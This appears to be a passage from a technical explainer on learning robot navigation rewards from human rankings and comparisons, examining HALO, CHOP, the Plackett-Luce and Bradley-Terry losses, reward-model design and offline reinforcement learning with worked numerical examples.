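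HALO applies the idea to actions that can be very similar. In the example, the first and third actions differ by 0.3 radians per second, or about 17 degrees of heading after one second. The operator's choice is weak evidence that one is better, because SCAND's drivers differed in style and, as the CHOP paper points out, recorded commands contain joystick noise and delays.

The operator may also have had reasons that the image doesn't show, since SCAND's drivers walked behind the robot and could look around. Seneviratne and colleagues show one frame in which the operator turns sharply left, possibly into oncoming traffic, and suggest that something outside the frame may explain it. In another, the operator turns right over a kerb and through a dense group of people, which may have been feasible because the robot had legs. Unless an annotator flags such an action as suboptimal, it ranks first,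 and a model that receives only the image is trained to treat it as the best choice for any robot.

Danger frames are the main exception to imitation, since the correction replaces what the operator did. However, the ranking may leave out the recorded mistake. Suppose the robot is driving straight at a wall and the correction is a left turn at 0.9 radians per second. A grid with steps of 0.3 would run from 0.3 to 1.5, which excludes driving straight ahead. The model would learn which left turn is best, but it would have no direct evidence that any of them is better than driving into the wall. The team describes the grid as spanning the robot's field of view, so the actual steps may be wide enough to include driving straight.

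CHOP collects comparisons directly from people, whereas HALO calculates them from yes-or-no answers. CHOP's annotators see two paths drawn on the same image and choose the safer or more appropriate one. Each scene has four candidate paths, including the recorded one, and two annotators judge it independently. They agreed 79.3 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Seneviratne and colleagues found that annotators often preferred stopping, especially in crowded or ambiguous scenes, although SCAND's operators rarely stopped. HALO's questions give annotators little opportunity to express that preference. If an annotator answers that the robot can slow down, slower actions move up the ranking, but never above what the operator did. Stopping can rank first only if the operator stopped, or if the annotator flagged the frame and the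 correction was to stop.

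## How does a ranking loss turn an order into reward values?

A ranking shows which of two actions is better but not by how much. The robot needs the size of the difference to weigh a better movement against, for example, an extra metre to the goal. HALO obtains it by treating each ranking as the result of a random process whose probabilities depend on the rewards. Training adjusts the rewards until the rankings in the dataset become likely.

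### Picking the best remaining option

The process is the Plackett-Luce model, which combines work by the psychologist Duncan Luce (1959) and the statistician Robin Plackett (1975). It describes ranking as a series of picks: take the best option, set it aside, take the best of the rest, and continue until nothing is left. Each pick is uncertain. If option i has reward r_i, the probability of picking it from the options still available is

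$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The maximum-entropy method for recorded drives uses the same formula, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. There the options are all the possible paths, and the recording reveals only the first pick. A ranking reveals all of them. With n actions numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole order is the product of the picks:

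$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{r_k}}$$

If slowing down, turning slightly left and turning hard right have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that slowing down is ranked first is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. The chance that the slight left turn is then ranked above the hard right turn is 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The probability of the full order is therefore 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

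The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Here the loss is 0.721, and it would be zero if the probability were 1. The reverse order has a probability of only 0.024 and a loss of 3.721, so training on a dataset full of reversed rankings would change the rewards a lot.

The gradient determines how they change. At each pick, training raises the reward of the action that came first, in proportion to one minus its probability. It lowers the reward of every other available action in proportion to that action's own probability. For the correct order, the pushes are:

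| | Slow down | Slight left | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pick | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| Second pick | – | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Total | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 |

With only two options there is one real pick, and dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^(r₁) gives

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It predicts that an option whose reward is one point higher than the other's will win 73 per cent of comparisons, and that one with a three-point lead will win 95 per cent. Much of the work on learning from human preferences uses this two-option version. For example, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* to make simulated robot hands move more naturally. Five people judged about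 1,000 pairs of videos in each round of training.

### A separate constant for every image

Adding 10 to all three rewards in the example multiplies every numerator and denominator by e¹⁰, so the probability stays at 0.486 and the loss at 0.721. The pushes in the table also add up to zero, so the ranking never moves the average reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons generally identify only the differences between rewards, and that fixing their level requires an extra rule.

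Each HALO ranking contains actions from a single image, so the unknown constant can differ between images without affecting how well the rewards fit the rankings.

Suppose a robot can be in an empty corridor or a busy one. In the empty corridor it can wait, or move on into the busy one. In the busy corridor it can wait or keep moving, and either way it remains in the busy corridor. Two rewards give the same order in both images:

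| Image | Action | Next image | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | Move on | Busy corridor | 1 | 1 |
| Empty corridor | Wait | Empty corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Busy corridor | Move on | Busy corridor | 1 | −1 |
| Busy corridor | Wait | Busy corridor | 0 | −2 |

Reward B is reward A with two points subtracted for every action in the busy image. A planner that compares actions at one moment picks "move on" in both images under either reward, because the constant cancels. The constant does affect a policy that adds up reward over time. With a discount of 0.99, moving on forever earns 1 + 99 = 100 under reward A and 1 − 99 = −98 under reward B, while waiting in the empty corridor earns 0 under both. The policy trained on reward B therefore never leaves the empty corridor, although every ranking places moving on above waiting.

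Seneviratne and colleagues use their reward in both ways. The Dynamic Window planner compares actions within one image, so the constant does no harm. The policies trained with IQL and TD3+BC learn from rewards added up over a drive. In their formula, one point of HALO's reward counts as much as one metre of distance to the goal. If the reward model happened to score every action in crowded images five points lower, the policies would avoid such images as if each step there put them five metres further from the goal.

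People could determine the constants by comparing whole drives that pass through different images. For example, a preference for driving through the busy corridor over a long wait outside it would rule out reward B. T-REX's rankings of stretches of behaviour provide some of this information, but HALO's single-image rankings provide none.

Without any new labels, the program could also shift the rewards in each image so that the best action scores zero and every other action scores below zero. The highest possible total would then be zero, which a policy reaches only by taking the best action every time. Adding up the rewards would therefore lead to the same behaviour as comparing them one image at a time, but the rewards could no longer reflect that some places are worse to be in than others.

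When people judge single actions, they probably consider what happens next. Braking for a pedestrian, for example, looks good because of what happens in the following seconds. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues model comparisons of single actions as judgements about Q, the long-run value, and only comparisons of whole trajectories as judgements about summed reward. HALO's rankings start from the choices of an operator, who also looks ahead, so its scores may be closer to long-run values than to one-step rewards. If they are, a planner that picks the highest score uses them correctly, but a policy that sums them counts future rewards more than once.

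### What sets the size of the gaps

Unlike adding a constant to every reward, scaling the rewards changes the loss. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of the correct order from 0.486 to 0.764 and cuts the loss from 0.721 to 0.270. If the same order comes up every time, wider gaps always reduce the loss, so no finite gap is best. The inverse reinforcement learning example had the same problem, where the driver never cut through a conversation and so the penalty for doing so grew without limit.

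Disagreement among human annotators limits the gaps between rewards. If 73 per cent prefer braking to steering, the best-fitting reward for braking is one point higher. HALO's program sorts computed scores, so the same answers and operator's action always produce the same order, apart from ties. Disagreement can come only from similar images with different labels.

Seneviratne and colleagues add three terms to the loss that affect the size of the rewards:

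| Term | Weight | Effect on the gaps | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 1 | Widens them while the order is consistent | None |
| Diversity | 2.0 | Ties them to the distance between actions | None |
| Focal regression | 0.05 | Pulls each reward towards a target score | Pulls it towards the targets |
| L2 | 0.01 | Narrows them | Pulls it towards zero |

*L2* is a penalty on the sum of the squared rewards. If two actions always come in the same order and the penalty is combined with the ranking loss alone, a weight of 0.01 gives rewards of about +1.7 and −1.7, a gap of about 3.4. A weight of 0.1 would give a gap of about 1.6. The penalty restores both the scale and the level of the rewards, but the values depend on a weight that the designers chose and don't measure how strongly anyone preferred one action to the other. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep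 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some language-model developers collect that information directly by having raters mark a response as slightly or significantly better, and the loss then uses a margin or a fractional label to match.

*Focal regression* compares each reward with a target and penalises the error, raised to a power above two:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat r - r)^2 \cdot |\hat r - r|^{\gamma}\right]$$

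This γ is separate from the discount factor. If it is 1, an error of 0.1 contributes 0.001 and an error of 2 contributes 8, so the term mostly prevents large deviations. The targets appear to be the preference scores that the program uses to compute the ranking. In the earlier example of a pedestrian on the right, the operator's action scores 0.23, or 0.69 once multiplied by the scene factor λ, and the worst actions score almost zero.

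Such targets conflict with the ranking loss. If all 25 rewards are equal, every order is equally likely and the loss is 58.0. Rewards that exactly matched the multiplied targets in the example would reduce it only to about 56. The ranking loss therefore favors rewards that are further apart than this term does, and their final spread depends on the weights.

Focal regression is also the only term that could make the constants reflect human judgment. If its targets include λ, they average between 0.04 and 0.2 in ordinary images and slightly below zero in images an annotator flagged as dangerous, so the flag would lower the reward in those scenes. But the paper describes the targets as "raw" scores, which may mean the scores before λ. In that case they average 0.04 in every image, and the annotator's opinion of the scene doesn't affect the constant.

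*Diversity* is the term with the largest weight. For two actions a distance d apart whose rewards differ by g, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; d - g/c) + \max(0,\; cg - d)$$

and the term is the average of this penalty over pairs of actions.

Seneviratne and colleagues describe the loss as a penalty on gaps that are too small, but its second part also penalises gaps that are too large. If the constant c is 1, only a gap of exactly d avoids a penalty. If c is 0.5, any gap between half of d and twice d avoids one. The paper does not give the value of c used.

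This rule suits open ground, where similar movements have similar results, but it fails near obstacles. Suppose a robot is driving at 0.8 metres per second towards a lamp post. Turning left at 0.3 radians per second moves it almost half a metre sideways in two seconds, enough for a small robot to miss the post. Driving straight and turning are only 0.3 apart as actions, so with c at 1 the term pushes the reward gap between them towards 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means the turn is preferred to the crash 57 per cent of the time. The term pushes towards the same gap in an empty plaza, where the two movements are equally good.

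How much this matters depends on how strong the diversity term is relative to the ranking loss. As written, the formulas favour the ranking loss, because it is a sum over 24 picks while the diversity term is an average over 300 pairs, which gives each pair an effective weight below 0.01. With a weight that small, a consistent ranking could keep scores several points apart. Training the model without the diversity term and comparing its scores near obstacles would settle the question, but Seneviratne and colleagues don't report this test.

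### One ranking or 300 pairs

A ranking of 25 actions implies 25 × 24/2 = 300 pairwise comparisons. Seneviratne and colleagues argue that the Plackett-Luce loss is more efficient because it avoids making all of them, and that it gives "a more stable loss landscape".

The efficiency argument is weak for HALO. A program computes the order under either loss, so no person would have to make the 300 comparisons. The network also has to score the same 25 actions either way, and 300 subtractions take very little computation next to that. The team did not test the stability argument by training a version with a pairwise loss. HALO's training curves contain spikes, which the team attributes to the learning rate schedule, and the team stopped training early when overfitting appeared.

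Splitting rankings into pairs is common elsewhere. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked several responses to each prompt, and the developers converted each ranking into all its pairs. This treats the pairs as independent evidence, though they are not. If braking ranks above steering and steering ranks above driving on, comparing braking with driving on adds no new information.

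Zhu and colleagues compared the shortcut with the full ranking loss, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true weights as the data grow, but with enough data the full ranking loss has the smaller error. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full loss was more accurate with four options per ranking, and its advantage was larger with nine.

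These results do not transfer directly to HALO, because its rankings are not random draws from the model. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) uses a Plackett-Luce model with a temperature that controls the noise. As the temperature approaches zero, the option with the higher reward always comes first. HALO's sorted lists correspond to that limit, so they contain no noise for the better method to average out.

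Longer rankings should generally help, but earlier error bounds did not improve as rankings grew longer, and some became worse. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, obtained a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(TK), where T is the number of rankings and K the number of options in each. If the actual error follows this bound, one ranking of 25 options reduces it as much as about 12.5 pairwise questions would, far fewer than the 300 pairs the ranking implies. The bound requires an algorithm that selects sets of options about which the current model is uncertain, whereas HALO always uses a grid around the reference action.

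Lee and colleagues also found that splitting rankings into pairs worked better in their experiments than using the full loss, and was faster overall. Pairs saved time when choosing which options to show people, a step HALO doesn't have. Updating the model was slower with pairs, which gives HALO's efficiency claim a little support.

The extra value of a ranking comes from the order of the losers. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proved that being told only the winner of a larger set makes learning no faster than comparing pairs. In HALO, the order of the losers comes mostly from the program's temperature settings, so the extra information is mainly about those settings. The loss also gives every pick the same weight. In the pedestrian example, which of two fast right turns comes last counts as much as whether the operator's action comes first.

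People could not easily produce such long rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people to rank no more than seven options. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) also assume that people judge large sets poorly, although in their tests they needed fewer rankings when each contained more options.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the losses on robot tasks, with an AI model in place of human judges. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. Four times in each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI that accepts images, ranked three, four or five pictures by how close the task was to completion. One group of runs used the Plackett-Luce loss. A second used the same kind of rankings split into pairs, and a third showed the model only two pictures at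 a time. Each run lasted 100,000 simulation steps, and the team repeated every condition five times. The average success rates were:

| Pictures per question | Loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
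| 5 | Split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| 2 | Bradley-Terry | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The Plackett-Luce loss did better than split pairs in three of the nine matched comparisons and worse in six. Its average success rate was 52 per cent, against 54 per cent for split pairs. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise the button task with five pictures, where the Plackett-Luce loss succeeded 26 per cent of the time and split pairs 7 per cent. The p-value there was 0.045 before correction for the number of tests and 0.405 afterwards, so chance could explain the difference. With only five runs per condition and standard errors as high as 22 percentage points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

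Asking the model about two pictures at a time worked as well as asking it for rankings, with about 728 calls per run in both cases. The choice of pictures seems to have mattered more than the loss. With just one ranking of three pictures per round on the drawer task, the success rate was 27 per cent for random pictures and 93 per cent for pictures from different stages of the task. That test had only three runs per condition, but the gap is much larger than any between the losses on that task. This suggests that the spacing of HALO's 25 candidate actions deserves at least as much attention as the loss.

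### Near-duplicates, near-certainties and ties

In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of picking option i over option j are e^(r_i − r_j), regardless of the other options. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It simplifies the arithmetic, but it is wrong when some options are nearly the same.

Suppose a pedestrian stands ahead, and operators pass on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The two actions get equal rewards. If we add a second left turn, at 0.31 radians per second instead of 0.30, operators would presumably still go left half the time and split that half evenly between the two versions. But with three equal rewards, the model predicts that they go left two-thirds of the time. Fitting it to the operators' choices of 25, 25 and 50 per cent would make the right turn's reward 0.69 higher than each left turn's, only because the left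 turn appears twice.

Full rankings have a similar problem. If all three turns have equal rewards, the model places the right turn between the two left turns in a third of rankings. But someone who prefers left would rank both left turns first, and someone who prefers right would rank both last. A mixture of several reward models can represent this split, but a single model can't.

HALO's grid consists of neighbouring actions, so it contains many near-duplicates. Because a program orders them, human choices don't distort the result in the way just described. But the loss still treats the ranking of the reference action above its closest neighbour as a real preference, and in images with consistent labels it keeps widening the gap between their rewards.

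Near-certain preferences cause a different difficulty, and navigation has many of them, because almost everyone prefers any safe movement to a collision. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example that is easy to adapt to a robot. Suppose people prefer braking to driving into a pedestrian in 99 per cent of comparisons, and prefer steering round the pedestrian to driving into them in 98 per cent. Nobody has compared braking with steering, so the model infers that preference from the other two. If training changes the 99 per cent to 98.01, the model predicts an even split between braking and steering. If training changes it to 99.99, the model predicts that braking wins 99.5 per cent of the time. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96 per cent, but their formula gives 99.5.) An error of one percentage point in a near-certain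 preference can thus determine whether the model predicts a clear preference between the two safe actions.

Xu and Kankanhalli show that rankings of three or more options are less sensitive to this than pairs, which supports HALO's use of rankings. A HALO ranking also compares braking and steering directly, so the model doesn't have to infer their order from how each compares with the collision.

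The model cannot represent ties, since every pick has exactly one winner. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes Roger Davidson's 1970 extension, which adds "no preference" as a third possible answer. The probability of "no preference" is proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' strengths, e^(r_i) and e^(r_j). In the simplest case, two equal options tie a third of the time, and options two points apart tie 24 per cent of the time.

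Ding and colleagues gave their raters a "Not Sure" button, while Katkuri and colleagues instructed the AI model to produce a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". HALO's program could break its ties between left and right turns at random, which would avoid the bias of a fixed rule without changing the loss. Over many images, each action would come first about half the time, so the best-fitting rewards for the two would be equal.

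## How does the model score an action from an image, and how does the robot use the score?

HALO's reward model takes one camera image and one candidate action and returns one score. Suppose a robot is driving at 0.8 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing two metres ahead. The robot can keep going straight, (0.8, 0), or turn slightly left, (0.8, 0.3). The model scores both actions with the same image, so any difference between the scores depends on how the network combines the image with the action.

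### From an image and a path to one number

The network that Seneviratne and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. *Describing the image.* DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images, divides the picture (224 × 224 pixels) into a 16 × 16 grid and turns each of the 256 patches into a list of 384 numbers. The team kept DINOv2 frozen, which means that HALO's training doesn't change it. Further layers, which training does change, mix information between the patches.
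2. *Drawing the path.* The program simulates the action for a fixed time and projects the resulting path onto the image using a homography, a formula that maps points on flat ground to points in a picture. This produces a mask of 32 × 32 cells, with a 1 wherever the path runs and a 0 elsewhere.
3. *Weighting the patches.* A small network turns the mask into 256 weights between 0 and 1, one for each patch.
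4. *Scoring.* The program multiplies each patch's numbers by its weight and combines the results into one list of 384 numbers. The final layers turn that list into the reward.

In the example, the straight path covers 2.4 metres in three seconds and crosses the spot where the pedestrian stands. The left turn passes about 0.9 metres to the side of that spot. The two masks therefore emphasise different patches, so the final layers receive different numbers.

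The network that produces the weights has only 665 adjustable numbers, according to the published layer sizes. It never receives the image, so an action gets the same weights whether its path crosses empty pavement or a person. Any difference in score between those two cases has to come from the patch descriptions and the final layers.

Seneviratne and colleagues don't report a version of HALO without the mask, but their later work on CHOP provides some indirect evidence about whether focusing on parts of the image helps. CHOP's reward model receives a path as a series of points and learns which few places in the image to sample for each point, with no projected mask. On validation data, it scored the path people preferred above the alternative in 87.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 84.6 per cent for a version that drew on the whole image for every point. This 3.1-point benefit is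 small, and it is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run.

### What the mask leaves out

The action reaches the final layers only through the mask, so two actions with the same mask get the same score. This is a problem for slow, sharp turns. A robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second and turns at 1 radian per second never gets more than 0.3 metres ahead of its starting point. Most forward-facing cameras can't show ground that close, so the mask would be nearly or completely empty. Stopping, turning left on the spot and turning right on the spot would also give empty masks, so the model couldn't tell these actions apart. The corrections that HALO assigns to danger frames typically combine a low speed with a sharp turn, so they may be among the actions the mask describes worst.

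Obstacles outside the image are missing too, and the model does not use earlier images. In tests, the robot sometimes steered around an obstacle and then turned back towards it once it was out of the camera's view.

The robot also did little to account for its own width, which Seneviratne and colleagues attribute to training data from robots of different sizes. They don't say whether the mask is a thin line or a band as wide as the robot. If it is a line, robots 40 and 70 centimetres wide would get the same mask for a path through a 60-centimetre gap, though only the narrower one fits. Drawing the path at the robot's true width would give the model that width, as precisely as a 32 × 32 grid allows.

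The homography adds another source of error because it assumes flat ground and so misplaces the path on a ramp or beyond a kerb. It also depends on the camera's height and angle, so each robot needs its own homography.

### Adding a destination

HALO's learned reward has no information about where the robot is going, but the operators had destinations, and these affect the rankings. Suppose half the operators at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, and the annotators have no preference. When the operator turns left, HALO ranks the left turn first, going straight second and the right turn last, because going straight is closer than turning right to what the operator did. When the operator turns right, the order reverses. The Plackett-Luce rewards that best fit this mixture are 0.35 points higher for going straight than for either turn, even though there is a wall straight ahead.

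To give the robot a destination, the team started from its hand-written reward and replaced the obstacle cost with HALO's score:

$$R(v,\omega) = -\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\,d_{\text{goal}} + 1.0\,\theta_{\text{err}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{5}\,R_{\text{HALO}}(s,a)$$

The table compares this formula with the original and with the cost that the team used in a planner:

| Term | Hand-written reward | Reward for training policies | Planner cost |
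|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 1/5 | 1/5 | Kept |
| Heading error | 1.0 | 1.0 | Kept |
| Obstacles, from lidar | 1/8 | Removed | Removed |
| Abrupt changes of action | 1.0 | Absent from the printed formula | Kept |
| HALO's score | – | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Much of the reward is therefore still hand-written, including the weight of the learned part relative to the rest. One point of HALO's score offsets about 11 degrees of heading error. At the T-junction, the 0.35-point advantage of driving at the wall offsets only 4 degrees, so the goal terms could easily outweigh it. But those terms contain no information about walls or people and favour the straight line to the goal, so the robot detours only when HALO's score outweighs them.

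### Choosing among 25 movements

The simpler way to use the score is in a Dynamic Window planner. Five times a second, the planner simulates one second of motion for each of 25 combinations of speed and turning rate. It calculates a cost for each combination, subtracts one-fifth of HALO's score, and carries out the combination with the lowest result. DINOv2 has to process each image only once, because its output doesn't depend on the action.

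The original planner by Fox and colleagues also discards any movement from which the robot couldn't stop safely. Seneviratne and colleagues removed the obstacle cost and list the HALO planner among the methods that don't use lidar, so they presumably removed this check too. If so, avoiding collisions depends entirely on the learned score.

The planner adds HALO's score to other costs, so the size of the gaps between the actions' scores affects which action it chooses. If HALO's score were the only term, the right action would only need to score highest.

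Suppose the goal is ten metres straight ahead, beyond the pedestrian, and the planner uses the weights of the hand-written reward:

| Action | Distance to goal after 1 s | Extra cost compared with driving straight | HALO lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight at 0.8 m/s | 9.20 m | – | – |
| Slow to 0.4 m/s | 9.60 m | 0.48 | 2.4 points |
| Turn left at 0.3 rad/s | 9.21 m | 0.60 | 3.0 points |

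The planner chooses the left turn over driving straight only if HALO scores the turn at least 3.0 points higher. The ranking loss and the L2 penalty alone would allow a gap of about 3.4 points, but the diversity term could shrink the gap towards 0.3. The robot can therefore keep driving towards the pedestrian even when the reward model ranks every action correctly.

### ReViND and hand-chosen labels

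The other way to use the score is to label recorded drives with it and train a policy on them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation* (Shah, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2022) had already done this with hand-chosen rewards. Its system, ReViND, learned from 30 hours of public recordings made in an office park. Each step before the goal earned −1, except that steps on grass earned −0.25 in one version and steps in sunlight earned −0.25 in another. The team identified grass and sunlight with simple colour rules or with a classifier trained on a small set of hand-labelled images.

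The recordings didn't include suitable goals, so for each step, the program used a place the robot reached 10 to 70 steps later as the goal.

ReViND then used IQL, the algorithm from Kostrikov and colleagues, to turn these labels into long-run values. IQL trains Q(s, a) together with a second estimate, V(s), the value of a state. The target for Q is the label plus the discounted value of the next state:

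$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s')$$

The program fits V to the Q values of the recorded actions and, at ReViND's setting, penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, V settles at 0.9, close to the value of the better actions, rather than at the average, 0.5. The policy then learns to copy each recorded action with a weight of e^(β(Q−V)). If β is 1, an action worth one point more than another gets 2.7 times the weight.

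ReViND's rewards add up to a measure of travel time in which a step on grass counts as a quarter of a step. Ignoring the discount, a route over grass scores higher than a paved one if it takes less than four times as long. Shah and colleagues also kept every reward before the goal negative so that the robot always gains by reaching it.

ReViND relied heavily on these sums because its policy alone couldn't reach goals more than 20 metres away. The team first drove the robot around each test area and built a graph of places 10 to 30 metres apart. The value estimates set the weight of each link, and an ordinary route search found the path with the lowest total weight. With the grass reward, the average grass score rose from 0.16 to 0.86 (out of 1), with almost no loss of path efficiency. On routes of 150 to 500 metres, ReViND reached the goal in four of five trials, while IQL without the graph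 never did.

Shah and colleagues suggested that ReViND would be more practical if it accepted people's preferences, since a rule for grass or sunlight may not hold in a new place. Seneviratne and colleagues add that none of ReViND's rewards explicitly covers obstacles. HALO addresses both points, but its scores have no natural unit such as time.

### Labelling drives with a learned score

For HALO, the program calculates the goal-conditioned reward for every recorded step and uses the labelled steps to train a policy with IQL or TD3+BC. The robot then drives with this policy and no longer needs the reward model. The network that estimates Q receives the path mask, but the policy can't, because there is no path to draw until it has chosen an action. The policy instead uses the unweighted average of the 256 patch descriptions.

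This procedure makes little use of the information in the rankings. The program can label only the recorded action in each image, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened after any other action. Except in danger frames, the recorded action is the one ranked first. The labels therefore mainly reflect differences between images, which single-image rankings don't compare. The other 24 actions affect the labels only indirectly, through what the model learned from them about similar images.

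*Optimal Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes labelling recorded steps with rewards from building a model that can score any action. It shows that when people have compared pairs of recorded trajectories, each pair once, it is enough to label every step of the preferred trajectory +1 and every step of the other −1. Any offline algorithm can then train on these labels. On simulated benchmarks, this often worked about as well as training on the true rewards. SCAND has no such pairs, and giving +1 to each top-ranked action would label almost every step the same. A planner, however, needs a model that can score any action, because it must compare 25 movements in an image nobody has labelled.

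Summing scores can also affect whether and when the robot finishes. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied scores that measure how good each decision is. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, they compared choosing the highest-scoring action at each moment with training a policy on the summed scores. The two methods' results differed in 75 runs, and a simple rule predicted which method did better in 73 of them. If the robot can return to the same state with a positive total score, the trained policy keeps looping and never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the policy finishes as soon as it can, even when it should carry on.

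Under HALO's published formula, a robot could collect more reward by circling near the goal than by reaching it. Suppose the robot is one metre from the goal and facing it, and HALO scores each of its movements at 1.7. Each step then earns −0.2 + 0.34 = +0.14. The formula has no bonus for arriving, so if the drive ends at the goal, arriving only stops the robot from collecting more reward. IQL limits this risk because it copies recorded actions, and operators rarely circle their destination.

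TD3+BC is more exposed to errors in the values, because only its copying term holds the policy back from overvalued actions that nobody recorded. *SPLC* shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, trained simulated robots to cross crowds with four different rewards. Their own reward came from pairs of short recordings that a program compared automatically, first by collisions and then by progress towards the goal. The success rates in 500 tests were:

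| Reward | IQL | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Learned from human preferences | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| Learned with a method that allows for faulty labels | 92.2% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| SPLC | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

The four rewards gave almost the same result with IQL, and chance could explain the differences, but the choice of reward made a large difference with the other two algorithms. Good driving by a policy trained with IQL is therefore only weak evidence that its reward was good, at least on data like these.

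Policies trained offline are also unstable. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of these policies varied widely between episodes and depended on exactly when training stopped. Seneviratne and colleagues noticed something similar with HALO, where one saved version might drive well outdoors and another might avoid people better indoors.

CHOP uses its learned reward to train its policy without estimating long-run values. The policy outputs a short path, the frozen reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy to raise the score. A penalty on the distance from the original policy's path limits the change. The unknown constant for each image has no effect on this training. But people compared only four paths per image, and training can move the policy to any path between or beyond them, so the scores also have to be right for paths nobody judged.

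## How do other kinds of human feedback compare?

HALO's annotators answer five yes-or-no questions about an image, and a program turns the answers into a ranking. Other researchers have asked people to compare paths, take control of the robot, approve or disapprove of its driving, or choose between clips of it. These tasks demand different amounts of skill and attention, and each kind of answer leaves something unknown:

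| Feedback | What the person does | What an answer shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing paths | Picks one of two paths drawn on an image | Which path is better in that scene | Whether either path is acceptable |
| Overriding | Watches the robot and takes control | An action better than the robot's | Whether the actions left alone were good |
| Approving | Watches the robot and presses a button | Whether the driving met the person's standard | What would have been better |
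| Comparing clips | Watches two stretches of driving | Which stretch is better overall | Which moments made the difference |

### Comparing paths on one image

CHOP uses four paths for each SCAND image. One is the recorded path, and two are that path rotated left and right. For the fourth, an annotator indicates which side the robot should favour, if any, and the program draws a longer or shorter path to match. Different annotators then compare the paths in pairs.

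Each image has four paths, which make six pairs, so 187,920 images give the 1,127,520 pairs that Seneviratne and colleagues report. Eight annotators shared the work. If two annotators judged each pair separately, each of the eight made about 282,000 choices, which would take 235 hours at three seconds per choice.

However, the totals seem to be calculated rather than counted. The number of images is exactly six per second for SCAND's 8.7 hours. As with HALO's frames, consecutive images are nearly identical, so there are probably far fewer independent judgements than pairs. The total number of pairs also includes every possible pair, although annotators could answer "both bad" or "no preference" and the team left those answers out of training.

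Leaving out "both bad" as an answer loses useful information. If both paths lead into a wall, the robot should learn to avoid both, and a preference for one of them doesn't teach that. In CRESTE, Zhang and colleagues keep this information by having a person mark individual paths as unacceptable.

The simplest way to use CHOP's comparisons is to train a policy to copy the path that won the most comparisons in each image, without a reward model. Seneviratne and colleagues did this with three existing policies: OmniVLA, a large model that also accepts written instructions, and two smaller ones, GNM and ViNT. They also trained each policy with a reward model learned from the comparisons. They then counted near-collisions on 25 SCAND recordings held back for testing. A near-collision is a planned path that passes closer to an obstacle than the robot's width.

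| Policy | Before | Copying the winning path | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 2,453 | 897 | about 840 |
| GNM | 5,529 | 2,219 | 2,156 |
| ViNT | 5,192 | 3,848 | 3,497 |

(The figure of 840 follows from the average reduction the team reports.)

It is unclear which policies the "before" column measures. One version of the paper describes them as the original pretrained policies, while the revised version says they had already been fine-tuned to copy SCAND's recorded paths. The numbers are the same in both. If the policies had no SCAND training, some of the improvement may come from training on SCAND data at all, rather than from people's choices.

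The team also tested the policies on a four-legged robot indoors, with five runs for each combination of policy and scene. This table shows how many runs reached the goal before and after training on the winning paths:

| Policy | Open space, one person | Corridor with glass walls | Passage between desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 0 → 1 | 4 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
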